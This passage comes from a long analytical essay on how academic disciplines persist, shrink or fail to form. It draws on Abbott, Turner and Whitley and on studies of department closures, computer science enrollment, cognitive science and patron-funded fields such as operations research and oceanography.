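The best evidence for Abbott in this study is the stability of eighteen core fields, including physics, biology, economics, sociology, history and English, each present at half or more of the colleges in both 1980 and 2000. None spread by more than 8 percent, and only physical education declined by more than that. The definition somewhat overstates this stability, because it excludes any field that fell below half by 2000. Even so, the changes are impressively small for two decades in which some other fields multiplied and others nearly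 vanished. Library science, for instance, fell from 38 appearances to 14.

Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012), in *Declining Academic Fields in U.S. Four-Year Colleges and Universities, 1970—2006*, looked for declining fields and identified 22. Most were basic fields in the arts and sciences, but only a few had declined steeply. Glenn (2011), in *Traditional Language Programs Have Declined Steadily Over Decades*, gives the details of the study, which covered 1,263 colleges at the start and 1,416 at the end and counted a program only if students graduated from it. The share of colleges with a major in a Romance language fell from about 76 to 59 percent. For German it fell from about 44 to just under 27 percent, or from roughly 550 colleges to 380.

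History and mathematics also appeared to decline, but this was because most of the newer colleges never added them. Colleges that already existed in 1970 kept them. This harms Abbott's mechanism less than what happened to German, because a historian could still apply to all the old departments, while a Germanist had fewer places to apply to each decade.

Defenders of Abbott can reply that fields may shrink while the list of departments stays the same. Foreign languages as a whole are among the eighteen core fields. Spanish largely escaped the decline, and many colleges added Chinese or Arabic, so a department of modern languages could keep its name and replace a retiring Germanist with someone who teaches Arabic. Biology likewise stayed in the core between 1980 and 2000 while the mix of its subfields changed. In Brint's sample, the number of departments covering botany fell from 27 to 13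 and the number covering zoology from 24 to 9, while the number covering molecular and cell biology rose from 8 to 22.

The reply is right, but it narrows the claim. Enrollment seems to protect a short list of broad discipline names very well. It gives much less protection to the size of any one department or to the specialties within it, which can gain or lose positions within a generation. We can be fairly confident that American colleges will teach biology in thirty years, but whether they will employ botanists probably depends on student numbers and on what the other biologists want.

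### Which departments universities close

Departments can close as well as shrink. Osley-Thomas (2015), in *Are Universities Biased Against the Liberal Arts?*, followed more than 8,000 departments at 276 of the universities in the catalog data from 1975 to 2010. Osley-Thomas found that universities closed practical fields more often than liberal arts fields, though many people assume that universities under financial pressure cut philosophy and keep business.

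| Departments in | Closed outright | Closed, dropped from a joint department, or reduced to a program |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Humanities and languages | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Social sciences | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Engineering and computer science | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| Business | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Health professions | 13.4% | 24.6% |
| Library science and professional studies | 37.1% | 51.6% |

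At universities that grant doctorates, practical departments closed outright at nearly four times the rate of liberal arts departments, which here include the sciences. Universities also opened practical departments more often, so those fields did not disappear. Osley-Thomas calls this churning. A university drops one applied field when demand for it falls and adds another, but keeps history and chemistry because people expect a university to have them.

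The most direct test of the role of students compared programs with low enrollment. Between 1984 and 2012, universities were far more likely to close these programs in engineering than in languages. Osley-Thomas takes this as evidence that expectations about what a university should teach protect the liberal arts from market pressure. Cost could also be part of the explanation, because engineering needs laboratories and engineers earn higher salaries. Students from other departments could matter too, since a French program with four majors may still teach several hundred people who need to meet a language requirement.

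Osley-Thomas found that language programs were very safe, while Brint and colleagues found that German had disappeared from well over a hundred colleges. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study treated mergers. If a German department becomes part of modern languages, Osley-Thomas counts it as a survivor, but Brint and colleagues count German as lost once students stop graduating in it. Mergers were common. Of the liberal arts departments that existed in 1975, universities later merged 610 and closed 118 outright.

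A merger falls between closure and survival in its effect on the supply of faculty positions. The professors keep their jobs but no longer control what happens when one of them retires, because colleagues from other fields now vote on the replacement. Figures for closures alone therefore make the disciplines look more secure than they are, but even by the broader measure in the table, nine in ten humanities and social science departments still exist after 35 years.

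Universities sometimes close programs for reasons that have little to do with student numbers. Cantwell and colleagues describe the University of Tulsa, which announced in 2019 that it would close dozens of programs, many in the humanities and social sciences, and expand in areas such as cybersecurity. Its overall enrollment was not falling, and it had a large endowment for its size. But it dismissed no tenured professors, and the case drew attention partly because it was unusual.

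### The fall in computing enrollment

Computer science is among the largest departments on many campuses, but its enrollment has begun to fall. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) reports that enrollment in computer and information science fell between fall 2025 and fall 2026 by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges, and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6 percent over the same year, and health majors at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent, so students are evidently choosing other subjects rather than staying away from college. The Clearinghouse will publish final figures in January.

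The change can be abrupt on individual campuses. At Stanford, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees fell by 70 in 2026, or almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Those graduates had chosen the major a couple of years earlier, so degree counts lag behind current students' decisions. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class.

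The enrollment boom was larger than the fall has been so far. MarketWatch reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped 17 percent to 555 the next year. That is still nearly twice as many as in 2015. A department that hired too slowly to keep up with the boom may simply have smaller classes for a while.

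A department that did keep up has a harder problem. Under the invented rule from the food studies example, a department with 1,000 majors would have 40 professors. If it lost 12.4 percent of its majors, it would have about five more professors than the rule supports. If careers last thirty years, one or two professors retire each year, so the department would have to leave retirees unreplaced for almost four years to shrink by five. During that time it would have no jobs for new PhDs. When many departments do this at once, there can be almost no jobs nationally, even though no department has closed.

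Students from other majors could make up for some of the lost enrollment. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes growing interest in the subject among students who don't intend to major in it. If biology and economics majors fill the empty seats, computer science could justify keeping its faculty lines by teaching other departments' students, like the host departments in the example. But a department that teaches mostly introductory courses to outsiders has less need for specialists, and may prefer a good general teacher to another researcher in a narrow area such as alignment.

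## The fate of interdisciplinary fields inside universities

New academic fields usually begin among people who already have jobs in older ones. A few psychologists and computer scientists, for example, find that they are working on the same question, so they hold a conference and start a journal. Their students will need jobs, but no department advertises for people in the new field yet.

Attempts to help such fields go back about a century. An essay in Items, a publication of the Social Science Research Council, quotes the scholar Roberta Frank, who traced the word "interdisciplinary" to the Council's New York offices in the mid-1920s. The word was shorthand for research that involved at least two of the Council's seven constituent scholarly societies. In a 1937 report, the sociologist Louis Wirth wrote that much of the Council's talk of interdisciplinary research had "turned out to be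 a delusion." Most sociology departments at the time still had only one or two members.

Abbott argued that interdisciplinarity is about as old as the disciplines and does not threaten them. Jacobs makes a similar point with a volume from the 1960s. Reformers who attack academic "silos" today repeat many of its themes. One contributor, the social psychologist Donald Campbell, complained that specialists crowd together inside departments and leave gaps between departments. He wanted specialties to overlap like fish scales.

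This long coexistence is fairly weak evidence, since a reform can fail for decades before it succeeds. Abbott also needed to explain why the disciplines remain dominant.

### Problems and portable theories

Part of the explanation is intellectual. Suppose that in 1970 a sociologist, a psychologist and an economist study why young people in one city are joining gangs, and they learn a great deal. Twenty years later the gangs have changed, or the city is worrying about something else, and most of the findings are only of historical interest. But if the sociologist also worked out a general method for mapping who knows whom, other researchers can use it to study company boards or the spread of a disease.

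Abbott thought that knowledge about a particular problem competes badly with a discipline's theories and methods because it is usually less abstract. Problems also come and go, and they far outnumber disciplines, so a university with a department for each problem would have hundreds of small departments and would constantly need to close some and open others.

Hiring explains the rest. No university has a department of gang studies, so the researchers' doctoral students must find jobs as sociologists, psychologists or economists, and then teach and publish in those disciplines. After a generation, there may be nobody whose job is to study gangs using all three disciplines.

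A field can satisfy one of these two claims without the other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is so portable that economists, biologists and political scientists all use it. But it has almost no departments of its own, and universities hire game theorists mostly as economists or mathematicians. Nursing is the reverse. It exists to solve the practical problem of caring for patients, yet nursing schools mostly hire people with nursing PhDs.

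So a field apparently does not need very abstract knowledge to reproduce itself, and abstract knowledge can spread widely without a field of its own. The hiring claim seems to explain better which groups of researchers last, while the intellectual claim is better at explaining which ideas last.

### Three outcomes

A field that starts between disciplines may be absorbed into an existing one as a specialty. It may instead last for decades as an interstitial field, with programs and journals but little control over faculty positions, or it may become a discipline itself. The cases below include at least one of each outcome.

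| Field | Who controlled hiring | Undergraduate major | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social relations, 1946–1972 | Its own department at Harvard, but older disciplines almost everywhere else | Yes, at Harvard | Absorbed |
| Cognitive science, from the 1970s | Mostly psychology and other older departments | Yes, but it differs greatly between colleges | Interstitial, partly absorbed |
| American studies, from the 1930s | Mostly English and history departments | Yes | Interstitial |
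| Biochemistry, from the 1900s | Its own departments, at first in medical schools | Yes, but medical students came first | Discipline |
| Computer science, from the 1960s | Its own departments | Yes | Discipline |

### Harvard's Department of Social Relations

In 1946 Harvard put its sociologists, social and clinical psychologists, and cultural anthropologists into a new Department of Social Relations. The sociologist Talcott Parsons led it with the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Murray and the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn. The experimental psychologists kept their own department, and the archaeologists stayed in anthropology.

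Few interdisciplinary fields have had as much of what a discipline needs on its own campus as Social Relations, which had faculty lines, tenure votes, doctoral students and a popular undergraduate major. It also had an extremely abstract theory, set out in *Toward a General Theory of Action* (1951), in which Parsons, Edward Shils and their collaborators tried to give all the member fields one set of concepts. The sociologist George Homans later recalled objecting to the idea that the book might become the department's official doctrine.

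Harvard's Department of Social Relations had very few counterparts elsewhere. Its doctoral students specialized in sociology, social anthropology, or social or clinical psychology, and then looked for jobs in departments of those disciplines. This was sensible, since hardly any other university was looking for a specialist in social relations. But it meant that sociologists elsewhere decided whether a Harvard sociologist was any good, and Harvard had to hire people they respected.

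The founders held the Department of Social Relations together for a while, but Kluckhohn died in 1960 and Allport in 1967. The sociologists left to form their own department in 1970, and by 1972 Social Relations was no longer a separate department. Most of the remaining psychologists joined the experimentalists, and the anthropologists returned to anthropology.

In the model from the section on hiring, a few leading departments could establish a new label if they adopted it together. Harvard was a leading university, but it adopted the label almost alone. The market may not be the whole explanation, because many sociologists turned against Parsons's theory in the 1960s, and a more successful theory might have kept Harvard's department going for longer. Still, other sociology departments were also full of Parsons's followers, and they hired different sociologists when the fashion changed,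 because their discipline did not depend on any one theory.

### Cognitive science

Cognitive science is the study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists, anthropologists and AI researchers. Gentner (2019) recounts in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* that two AI researchers and two psychologists with a strong interest in AI founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. The Sloan Foundation commissioned a report on the new field in 1978, and three of the journal's founders set up the Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

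Forty years later, Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tested whether all this had produced a coherent field. They used four indicators:

- the departments of the authors of all 1,020 articles that *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000;
- the journals it cited, and that cited it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014;
- the subjects in which professors in cognitive science doctoral programs had earned their own PhDs;
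- the courses that 33 North American institutions required for a bachelor's degree in cognitive science.

The results on faculty and courses bear most directly on Abbott's argument. Cognitive science has never had more than a handful of departments that grant PhDs, and most of their professors trained in one of the older disciplines, though none trained in anthropology. As in gender studies, even the field's own departments mainly hire graduates of other fields.

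The cognitive science major is hardly the same from one college to the next. Only 8 of the 33 institutions (24 percent) required more than half of the coursework to be explicitly about cognitive science, and 7 (21 percent) required no such course. No subject, including cognitive science, was a core requirement at more than 80 percent of them. A new cognitive scientist, unlike a new sociologist, can't count on finding a familiar set of courses to teach at another college.

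The professors who run these programs know about the problem. *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* (Goldrick, 2025) describes a cognitive science program without a department. Students need 14 courses for the major, but only two of the required courses are specifically for cognitive science students, and the program has only half of one faculty position to itself. This is close to the imaginary food studies program with 100 majors and no faculty lines. *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education* (Lombrozo, 2025) notes that even cognitive science departments often rely on other departments for many of their courses.

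Psychologists have taken over much of cognitive science research. In Gentner's sample of early issues from each decade, psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in *Cognitive Science* in 1978 and over half in 2008. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) found that 57 percent of first authors in two leading cognitive science journals from 2012 to 2022 worked in psychology departments, compared with 59 percent in *Psychological Science*, a general psychology journal. The study did not count departments with mixed names, such as "psychological and brain sciences," as psychology, so the true figures are probably higher.

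The takeover may have leveled off. Gentner cites data showing that psychology's share of submissions to *Cognitive Science* fell from 78 percent in the early 2000s to 71 percent in 2015–2019. But the share from AI and computer science fell much further over the same period, from 25 to 12 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so authors could evidently name more than one discipline. Gentner points out that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require them to think about human cognition.

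### Why psychology took over

Núñez and colleagues favor an intellectual explanation. Cognitive science began from the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. Many anthropologists, biologists and neuroscientists gradually lost interest in that idea, and it still suited cognitive psychologists best.

Andrea Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, notes that psychologists may outnumber anthropologists in the field simply because psychology is a larger discipline, with ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors. If 1 percent of each discipline took up cognitive science, psychologists would outnumber anthropologists by the same ratio, despite equal interest. Bender thinks size doesn't fully account for the imbalance, and it can't easily explain why psychology's share doubled after 1978.

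The difference in numbers still matters, because a field that controls its own positions can correct for it. A cognitive science department with eight psychologists and no anthropologist can advertise for an anthropologist. A society or a journal can only choose among the people who turn up, and most of them will come from whichever discipline has the most jobs. This is probably one of the ordinary ways absorption happens without anyone planning it.

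Eleven commentaries responded to Núñez and colleagues, and several rejected the verdict of failure. Gentner wrote to two of the field's founders, and one, Don Norman, replied that he had never expected it to settle on one coherent account of cognition. Gentner concludes that cognitive science is doing fine, although she too worries about psychology's dominance. In *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin'* (2020), Núñez and colleagues replied that several disciplines had worked on the mind side by side without ever forming a cohesive field.

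Schunn (2019) objects in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* that psychology isn't coherent either. Psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, one of the first things they studied, and no one concludes that psychology has failed. Krishnan makes a similar point about English literature. If incoherent fields can have secure departments, incoherence alone cannot explain why cognitive science has so few.

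Schunn also defends the variety among cognitive science departments. Some lean toward psychology, others toward linguistics or neuroscience, and each can do well in its own specialty. If they were all the same, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt every one of them. Specialization helps each department compete, but it can hurt doctoral students, since someone trained in a department full of linguists is a doubtful candidate for one that specializes in neuroscience. Abbott's mechanism needs departments similar enough to hire one another's graduates, and specialization makes this harder.

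Cognitive science is therefore a mixed case. Its undergraduate programs multiplied in the 1980s and 1990s, as Brint and colleagues found, and they show no sign of disappearing. But as a research field, it has partly become a branch of psychology. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) still lists integrating research among the field's unsolved problems.

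### American studies

American studies is an even older interdisciplinary field. Scholars of American literature and history wanted to study the country's culture as a whole, and Harvard began a doctoral program in the history of American civilization in the late 1930s. The field gained a journal, *American Quarterly*, in 1949 and a national association in 1951. Many colleges offer the major, but most professors of American literature still work in English departments, and most historians of the United States work in history departments, where their colleagues decide who replaces them.

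Jacobs uses American studies to question the hope that interdisciplinary programs will reunite a fragmented university. The field set out to bring several subjects together. But beginning in the late 1960s, scholars founded separate programs in African American studies, women's studies and various ethnic studies that covered much of the same ground, so the number of academic units grew.

American studies also complicates Abbott's point about life cycles, because the United States is still a subject of interest. A field with a permanent subject and professors borrowed from other departments takes few resources to sustain, and may remain interstitial more or less indefinitely.

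### Two fields that became disciplines

Around 1900, the people who studied the chemistry of living things worked in physiology, organic chemistry, medicine and agriculture. American biochemists founded a journal in 1905 and a society in 1906, but many fields have done the same without gaining departments of their own. In *From Medical Chemistry to Biochemistry* (1982), the historian Robert Kohler attributes biochemistry's success largely to the reform of American medical schools. The reformed schools wanted their students to learn the chemistry of the body, so they needed people to teach it. Within a few decades many schools had biochemistry departments, and graduates of each could apply for jobs at the others.

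German scientists had done much of the pioneering research in biochemistry, but physiologists and organic chemists held the chairs and generally kept the subject inside their own institutes. German biochemistry had fewer jobs to offer but was no weaker intellectually. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of disciplines provides, though it covers only two countries, which differed in many other ways.

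Núñez and colleagues cite biochemistry as a field that integrated successfully, unlike cognitive science. But biochemistry is a better example of a new department than of a closed job market, because life science departments hire freely from one another.

Computer science came half a century later. Purdue University opened a department in 1962 and Stanford in 1965, and in 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, published a model undergraduate curriculum. The first departments had almost no computer science PhDs to choose from, so they hired mathematicians, engineers and physicists. Most of their professors now have a PhD in the field, so a field that starts by hiring heavily from other disciplines will not necessarily stay open to them.

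The early departments also avoided the trap in the hiring model, where the first university to adopt a new label usually loses more in placing its graduates than it gains at home. Few new fields are worth enough to a single campus to offset that loss. Computing may have been, because universities were buying computers anyway, students wanted to learn to program, and companies were eager to hire them. Good jobs in industry also made academic placement less important.

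In both fields, many institutions needed someone to teach roughly the same course at about the same time. By contrast, social relations had plenty of students but only at one university, and cognitive science has students at many colleges, but they take different courses. Neither kind of demand was enough to create a national job market.

### What research centers leave to departments

Universities often respond to a new field by founding a research center. The United States had nearly 10,000 university research centers in 2007. By comparison, the hiring data from Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore cover 12,832 departments at universities that grant PhDs. If centers could sustain disciplines the way departments do, there should be many more disciplines.

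Research centers can bring together people from different fields, buy equipment, and pay for temporary researchers. Gentner describes Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where young psychologists could talk about the mind with the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. But the psychologists still needed jobs afterward, and most of those jobs were in psychology departments.

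Suppose a center for the study of aging pays half of a sociologist's salary. The sociology department normally still runs the search, votes on tenure and decides what the sociologist teaches. If the sociologist leaves, the department may hire a replacement who doesn't study aging. The center usually has no major to bring in students and no PhD to award. If its main grant ends, it may have to close, and its professors go back to their departments full-time.

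This is convenient for a university, which can set up a center for an urgent problem and close it twenty years later without dismissing anyone who has tenure. Centers fit fairly well with Abbott's view that problems have life cycles, because centers can have them too. But a center is a poor way to ensure that anyone keeps working on the problem after the money runs out.

### New fields as movements

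Abbott's account includes little about the people who persuade a university to open a new department. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) focused on them in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*. They compared new fields and schools of thought to social movements, which must overcome resistance from people who benefit from the present arrangement.

In their theory, a movement is more likely to start when prominent scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field, so young researchers with a good idea but no famous allies would have a hard time. The movement then needs resources such as jobs, prestige and money, and places to recruit, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate programs. Its members also have to describe their aims in a way that appeals to other scholars.

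Jobs are among the resources on the list, so the theory overlaps with Abbott's. The two theories differ on how much a well-led movement can achieve in an unfavorable job market. Social relations had some of the most famous social scientists in the country, a Harvard department and an ambitious program. Cognitive science had the psychologist George Miller, the future Nobel laureate Herbert Simon and support from the Sloan Foundation. Neither field got departments at more than a few universities. Computer science in 1962 was arguably less prestigious than either, since many mathematicians saw it as a technical service, but a growing number of students wanted to take it.

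These cases suggest that student demand matters more than famous leaders, though they are few and others might suggest the opposite. A defender of Frickel and Gross could also say that social relations failed to win over scholars outside Harvard, which is a cause of failure in their theory. Their theory explains timing better than Abbott's does. Student demand does not create a department by itself, and somebody at Purdue had to argue for one in 1962, when other universities were still leaving computing to their mathematicians and engineers.

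The sociologist and philosopher Steve Fuller goes further and argues that today's disciplines began as interdisciplinary movements. In psychology, for example, Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the field's best-known early laboratory in 1879, had trained in medicine and held a chair of philosophy. The historian Harvey Graff, in another essay in Items, likewise describes interdisciplinary work as part of how modern disciplines such as biology formed. If they are right, it is odd to treat the disciplines as the normal state of knowledge and everything between them as a "hazy buzz."

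Fuller and Graff seem to be right about the origins, but timing also mattered. American psychologists were asking for departments around 1890, when universities were adding new ones quickly and few existing departments were strong enough to resist. Around 1980, cognitive scientists had to ask for positions that psychologists and linguists already held, so a movement that could have succeeded in 1890 could stall.

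The history of interdisciplinary fields is a reason to be careful about calling any of them a failure. An observer in 1885 could have described psychology as a topic that interested some philosophers and physiologists. Cognitive science is only about fifty years old, and it might yet get its own departments.

### Whether the successes refute Abbott

Abbott's argument can seem impossible to disprove because it fits every outcome. If a new field is absorbed into an older one or stays between disciplines, the explanation is that it lacked departments. If it becomes a discipline, as computer science did, Abbott can say that getting departments made it last. This last explanation is partly true by definition, since a discipline here means a field with departments at most universities.

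The essay on interdisciplinarity in *Items* cites Jacobs's finding that interdisciplinary fields tend to imitate disciplines once they have their own departments and faculty lines. This outcome wasn't inevitable. Computer science departments, for example, could have kept hiring mathematicians and engineers, but they mostly stopped.

The argument also implies that new disciplines should be rare, which can be tested. Since 1910, universities have created hundreds of interdisciplinary programs and thousands of centers, but only a few new disciplines have gained departments at most universities. Computer science is the clearest example, and communication, which grew out of speech and journalism, is probably another. This doesn't show that the job market is the cause, since tight budgets and the self-interest of existing departments would also keep new disciplines rare.

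A sharper test would be whether control over hiring predicts survival. If so, among fields of similar age and enrollment, those that mostly hire their own PhDs should lose fewer departments over the next twenty years than those that hire outsiders. Nobody seems to have done this study, and the available figures offer little support for the prediction. Nursing hires far fewer of its professors from other fields than history does, yet in Osley-Thomas's data, universities closed departments in the health professions more than four times as often as those in the humanities and languages.

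This comparison is crude because the health professions include many fields besides nursing, and universities were opening departments in those too. It still suggests that a closed job market gives a department limited protection, and that a university's idea of which subjects it should teach may protect the department more. Having departments does not guarantee a field's survival either. Library science had them for most of the twentieth century, yet more than a third of the departments in its category closed. One possible explanation is that library schools mainly train master's students and so never had the undergraduate half of the mechanism. This is reasonable, but less convincing because it was proposed only after the schools closed.

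The clearest counterexample would be a field without departments that trained its own successors for fifty years and found them jobs as members of that field. None of the cases above qualifies, but the graduates in those fields mainly wanted to become professors. Companies and government agencies can also hire specialists in a field that has no department or major.

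## Research fields supported by employers outside universities

A navy can employ people to study the ocean, and a drug company can employ people to test chemicals for genetic damage, even if few universities have departments for either subject. These researchers don't need faculty positions. Their field can last as long as employers want the work done, which may be longer or much shorter than a university department lasts.

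### Disciplines as cartels

*What Are Disciplines? And How Is Interdisciplinarity Different?* (Turner, 2000) compares disciplines to cartels, groups of sellers who agree to keep others out of their market. In Turner's account, the departments of a discipline award degrees under a common name, hire one another's graduates and turn away applicants trained elsewhere. If only one university awards a PhD in a subject, there is no exchange of graduates and therefore no discipline.

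Each department benefits because the others recognize its degree. Hiring is also easier, since a chemistry department in Oregon can assume that a chemist from Maryland knows the standard material.

Turner and Abbott describe nearly the same market but differ over how far its logic extends. Turner's cartel solves a problem for people who depend on students, because students will stop coming if they cannot find jobs. Turner argues that other forms of organization flourish where researchers do not depend on students. Turner (2017), in *Knowledge Formations*, adds that modern disciplines come from universities that combine research with teaching, and that alternatives to them have existed in the past. Abbott explains why departments outlast their rivals on campus but says much less about researchers who work elsewhere. A field might therefore be quite secure in a government laboratory even if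 it looks insecure from inside a university.

Turner's argument is weakest on recruitment. Government laboratories can ignore the cartel when they decide what to study, but they still depend on it for new employees. They rarely award PhDs, so they have to hire people whom universities trained, and most of those people come out of a discipline.

### Who judges the research

Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) questioned whether disciplines still controlled research, even in universities. Krishnan quotes Whitley's description of disciplines as units that both controlled a labor market and validated intellectual work. Whitley thought that in much of natural science the same units no longer did both.

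Whitley described the sciences as organizations in which people work for reputation. A researcher gets ahead by persuading colleagues that a result matters to their own work. When universities employed nearly all scientists and each discipline had its own journals, the colleagues who judged the research also controlled the jobs. After 1945, governments paid for much more research through agencies, hospitals and specialized institutes. A biochemist working on cancer could get a salary from a medical school and a grant from a health agency, and publish for readers trained in half a dozen fields. With several sources of money and several audiences, no single group of senior biochemists could decide which problems were worth studying.

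Abbott ties a field's survival to its control over faculty positions, while Whitley thought that groups without that control could direct research. The hiring records described earlier support Whitley's view in the life sciences, where molecular biology and cell biology departments take most of their professors from other fields. But the two are partly answering different questions, since universities could keep biology departments for another century while biologists take all their problems from fields that cut across those departments.

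Whitley's account is encouraging for a field without departments, because in his account money and reputation can come from elsewhere. But it also suggests that such a field will have trouble setting its own agenda. If researchers can choose among several funders, their field will tend to follow whichever are growing.

### Claims over a kind of work

Abbott described another route to stability in *The System of Professions* (1988), a study of lawyers, doctors, accountants and other experts in England, France and America published thirteen years before *Chaos of Disciplines*. He had already argued in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, an earlier paper on lawyers, that professions compete for work and that this competition determines their history. He called a profession's recognized claim over a kind of work its jurisdiction.

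In this theory, professional work has three parts. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain classifies the problem (diagnosis), reasons about its possible causes (inference), and does something about it (treatment). The profession then has to persuade others that this work belongs to its members. It can seek a law that bars outsiders, win over public opinion, or become the group that employers call when the problem comes up. Many claims end in a compromise. Nurses, for example, long worked under the authority of doctors, while lawyers and accountants divided much of the work on business taxes.

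Licenses alone give an occupation limited protection. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on Abbott's theory, quotes the claim that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks." Beauticians can obtain licenses, but medicine also had general theories of disease, which let doctors redescribe alcoholism or hyperactivity in children as medical conditions and take over work that others had been doing. Abbott also thought a profession could be too abstract, since clients lose patience with theories that don't lead to a treatment.

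This gives a field a source of security outside the university. Students and faculty positions still matter, because somebody has to develop the abstract knowledge and teach it to newcomers, but the field's members stay employed because outsiders keep bringing them a certain kind of problem. Krishnan likewise finds that disciplines linked to careers outside universities tend to be more successful at becoming professions.

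A discipline that claims a subject also needs people with jobs working on it. In *The Emergence of Sociology from Political Economy in the US*, Young (2004) applied Abbott's theory to economics and sociology. Economists sponsored the first American sociologists, and the two groups coordinated their annual meetings for more than three decades. Then Talcott Parsons and other sociologists claimed the institutions of capitalism as their own subject, and economists retreated toward the technical study of prices. Sociologists won the argument but never put many people to work on those institutions, which Young describes as a vacant lot between the disciplines.

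### Three fields and their patrons

Each of the following fields developed around a patron outside the universities and later lost some of that patron's money or interest.

| Field | First large patron | What changed | Later employers and funders | University positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations research | British and American armed forces, from the late 1930s | Peace in 1945; the US Army dropped its main contractor in 1961 | Armed forces, companies, consulting firms, universities | Many, mostly in engineering and business schools |
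| Oceanography | US Navy, from about 1941 | A 1969 law restricted military research; the Cold War ended | National Science Foundation, Navy, civilian ocean agency | Graduate schools and departments at a limited number of universities |
| Genetic toxicology | US Atomic Energy Commission, from the late 1940s | Congress abolished the Commission, effective 1975 | Regulators, federal health laboratories, drug and chemical companies | Few under the field's own name |

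### Operations research

Operations research is the use of data and mathematics to help organizations make decisions. It began in the late 1930s, when the Royal Air Force could detect enemy aircraft by radar but needed a reliable way to turn the reports into orders for its pilots, so it put civilian scientists to work alongside its officers. *History of Operations Research* (Gass and Assad, 2011) describes how similar groups then formed across the British and American armed forces. According to an article from INFORMS, the field's American professional society, 365 scientists had worked on the British effort by the time Germany surrendered.

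Much of the early work needed little mathematics. For instance, bombardiers in the American Eighth Air Force each decided when to drop their bombs until the statistician William Youden persuaded commanders to have all aircraft release their bombs together, on the lead bombardier's signal. Gass and Assad report that at least ten times as many bombs then hit the target.

Most of the scientists were civilians on temporary assignments with university posts to go back to, so their jobs could easily have ended in 1945. But the American services kept their research groups and gave them new problems in logistics and military planning. In 1948 the Army set up an Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University under Ellis Johnson. The historian William Thomas writes in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015) that enthusiasts hoped for a kind of super-profession that would absorb cost accounting,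 market research and the study of factory work. Johnson even proposed an operations research group for the White House.

Operations researchers underestimated the established professions they were competing with. In *Operations Research vis-à-vis Management* (2012), Thomas argues that this competition confined operations research to new mathematical techniques. One was linear programming, which finds the best plan when several resources are limited, such as the most profitable mix of fuels a refinery can make from the crude oil it has. Others dealt with waiting lines and how much stock a warehouse should hold. Many of these methods came from outside the field but became part of it.

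The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led one of the first wartime groups, disliked this turn toward mathematics. He thought a good operations researcher looked for results so obvious that nobody would need advanced statistics to see them. Thomas thinks the mathematics probably saved the profession, because accountants and managers could not easily supply it. This fits well with Abbott's theory that professions use abstract knowledge to defend their claims to work, although operations research ended up with a much smaller claim than its founders wanted.

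Not every historian accepts the emphasis on competition. Maurice Kirby, whose argument Thomas discusses, pointed out that operations research also spread slowly in Britain, where rival management professions were weaker. A researcher writing for the anthropology blog CASTAC also doubts that boundary disputes describe well how experts in this field worked. Perhaps most managers in the 1950s did not see what scientists could do for them.

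In 1961 the Army ended its operations research arrangement with Johns Hopkins and moved the work to a new nonprofit company. By then the field no longer depended on one contract. Oil companies, manufacturers and consulting firms were hiring operations researchers, and universities were training them. At MIT, the physicist Philip Morse organized a committee on the subject in 1952 and became the first director of an interdepartmental center in 1955.

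University positions followed, but usually in departments or schools named for other fields. Stanford had a separate department of operations research from 1967 until it merged with another department in 1996. At most universities, operations researchers work in business schools or in departments they share with industrial engineers. Operations research has been partly absorbed as an academic unit but has done better as an occupation. The US civil service has a separate job category for operations research analysts, with its own educational requirements. An applicant can meet them with a degree in the field or with enough coursework in mathematics and statistics, so the category protects the occupation much more than the degree.

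### Oceanography

American oceanography had two main centers before the Second World War. The Scripps Institution in California began as a marine biology station in 1903 and joined the University of California in 1912. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts opened in 1930 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and was not part of a university. Both were small, and Woods Hole was busy mainly in the summer.

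The Navy paid oceanographers to map the warm and cold layers of the sea because submarines could hide beneath them. Sound bends as it passes between layers, so a submarine beneath the right one is hard to detect from a ship above. At Scripps, Harald Sverdrup and Walter Munk worked out how to predict waves on a beach from distant winds, and taught the method to the weather officers who planned amphibious landings.

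After the war, the Office of Naval Research became oceanography's main patron. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that Navy money gave oceanographers excellent knowledge of the features of the sea that matter for hiding and finding submarines, but much less knowledge of marine life. Under Whitley's theory, one would expect this from a field with a single dominant funder.

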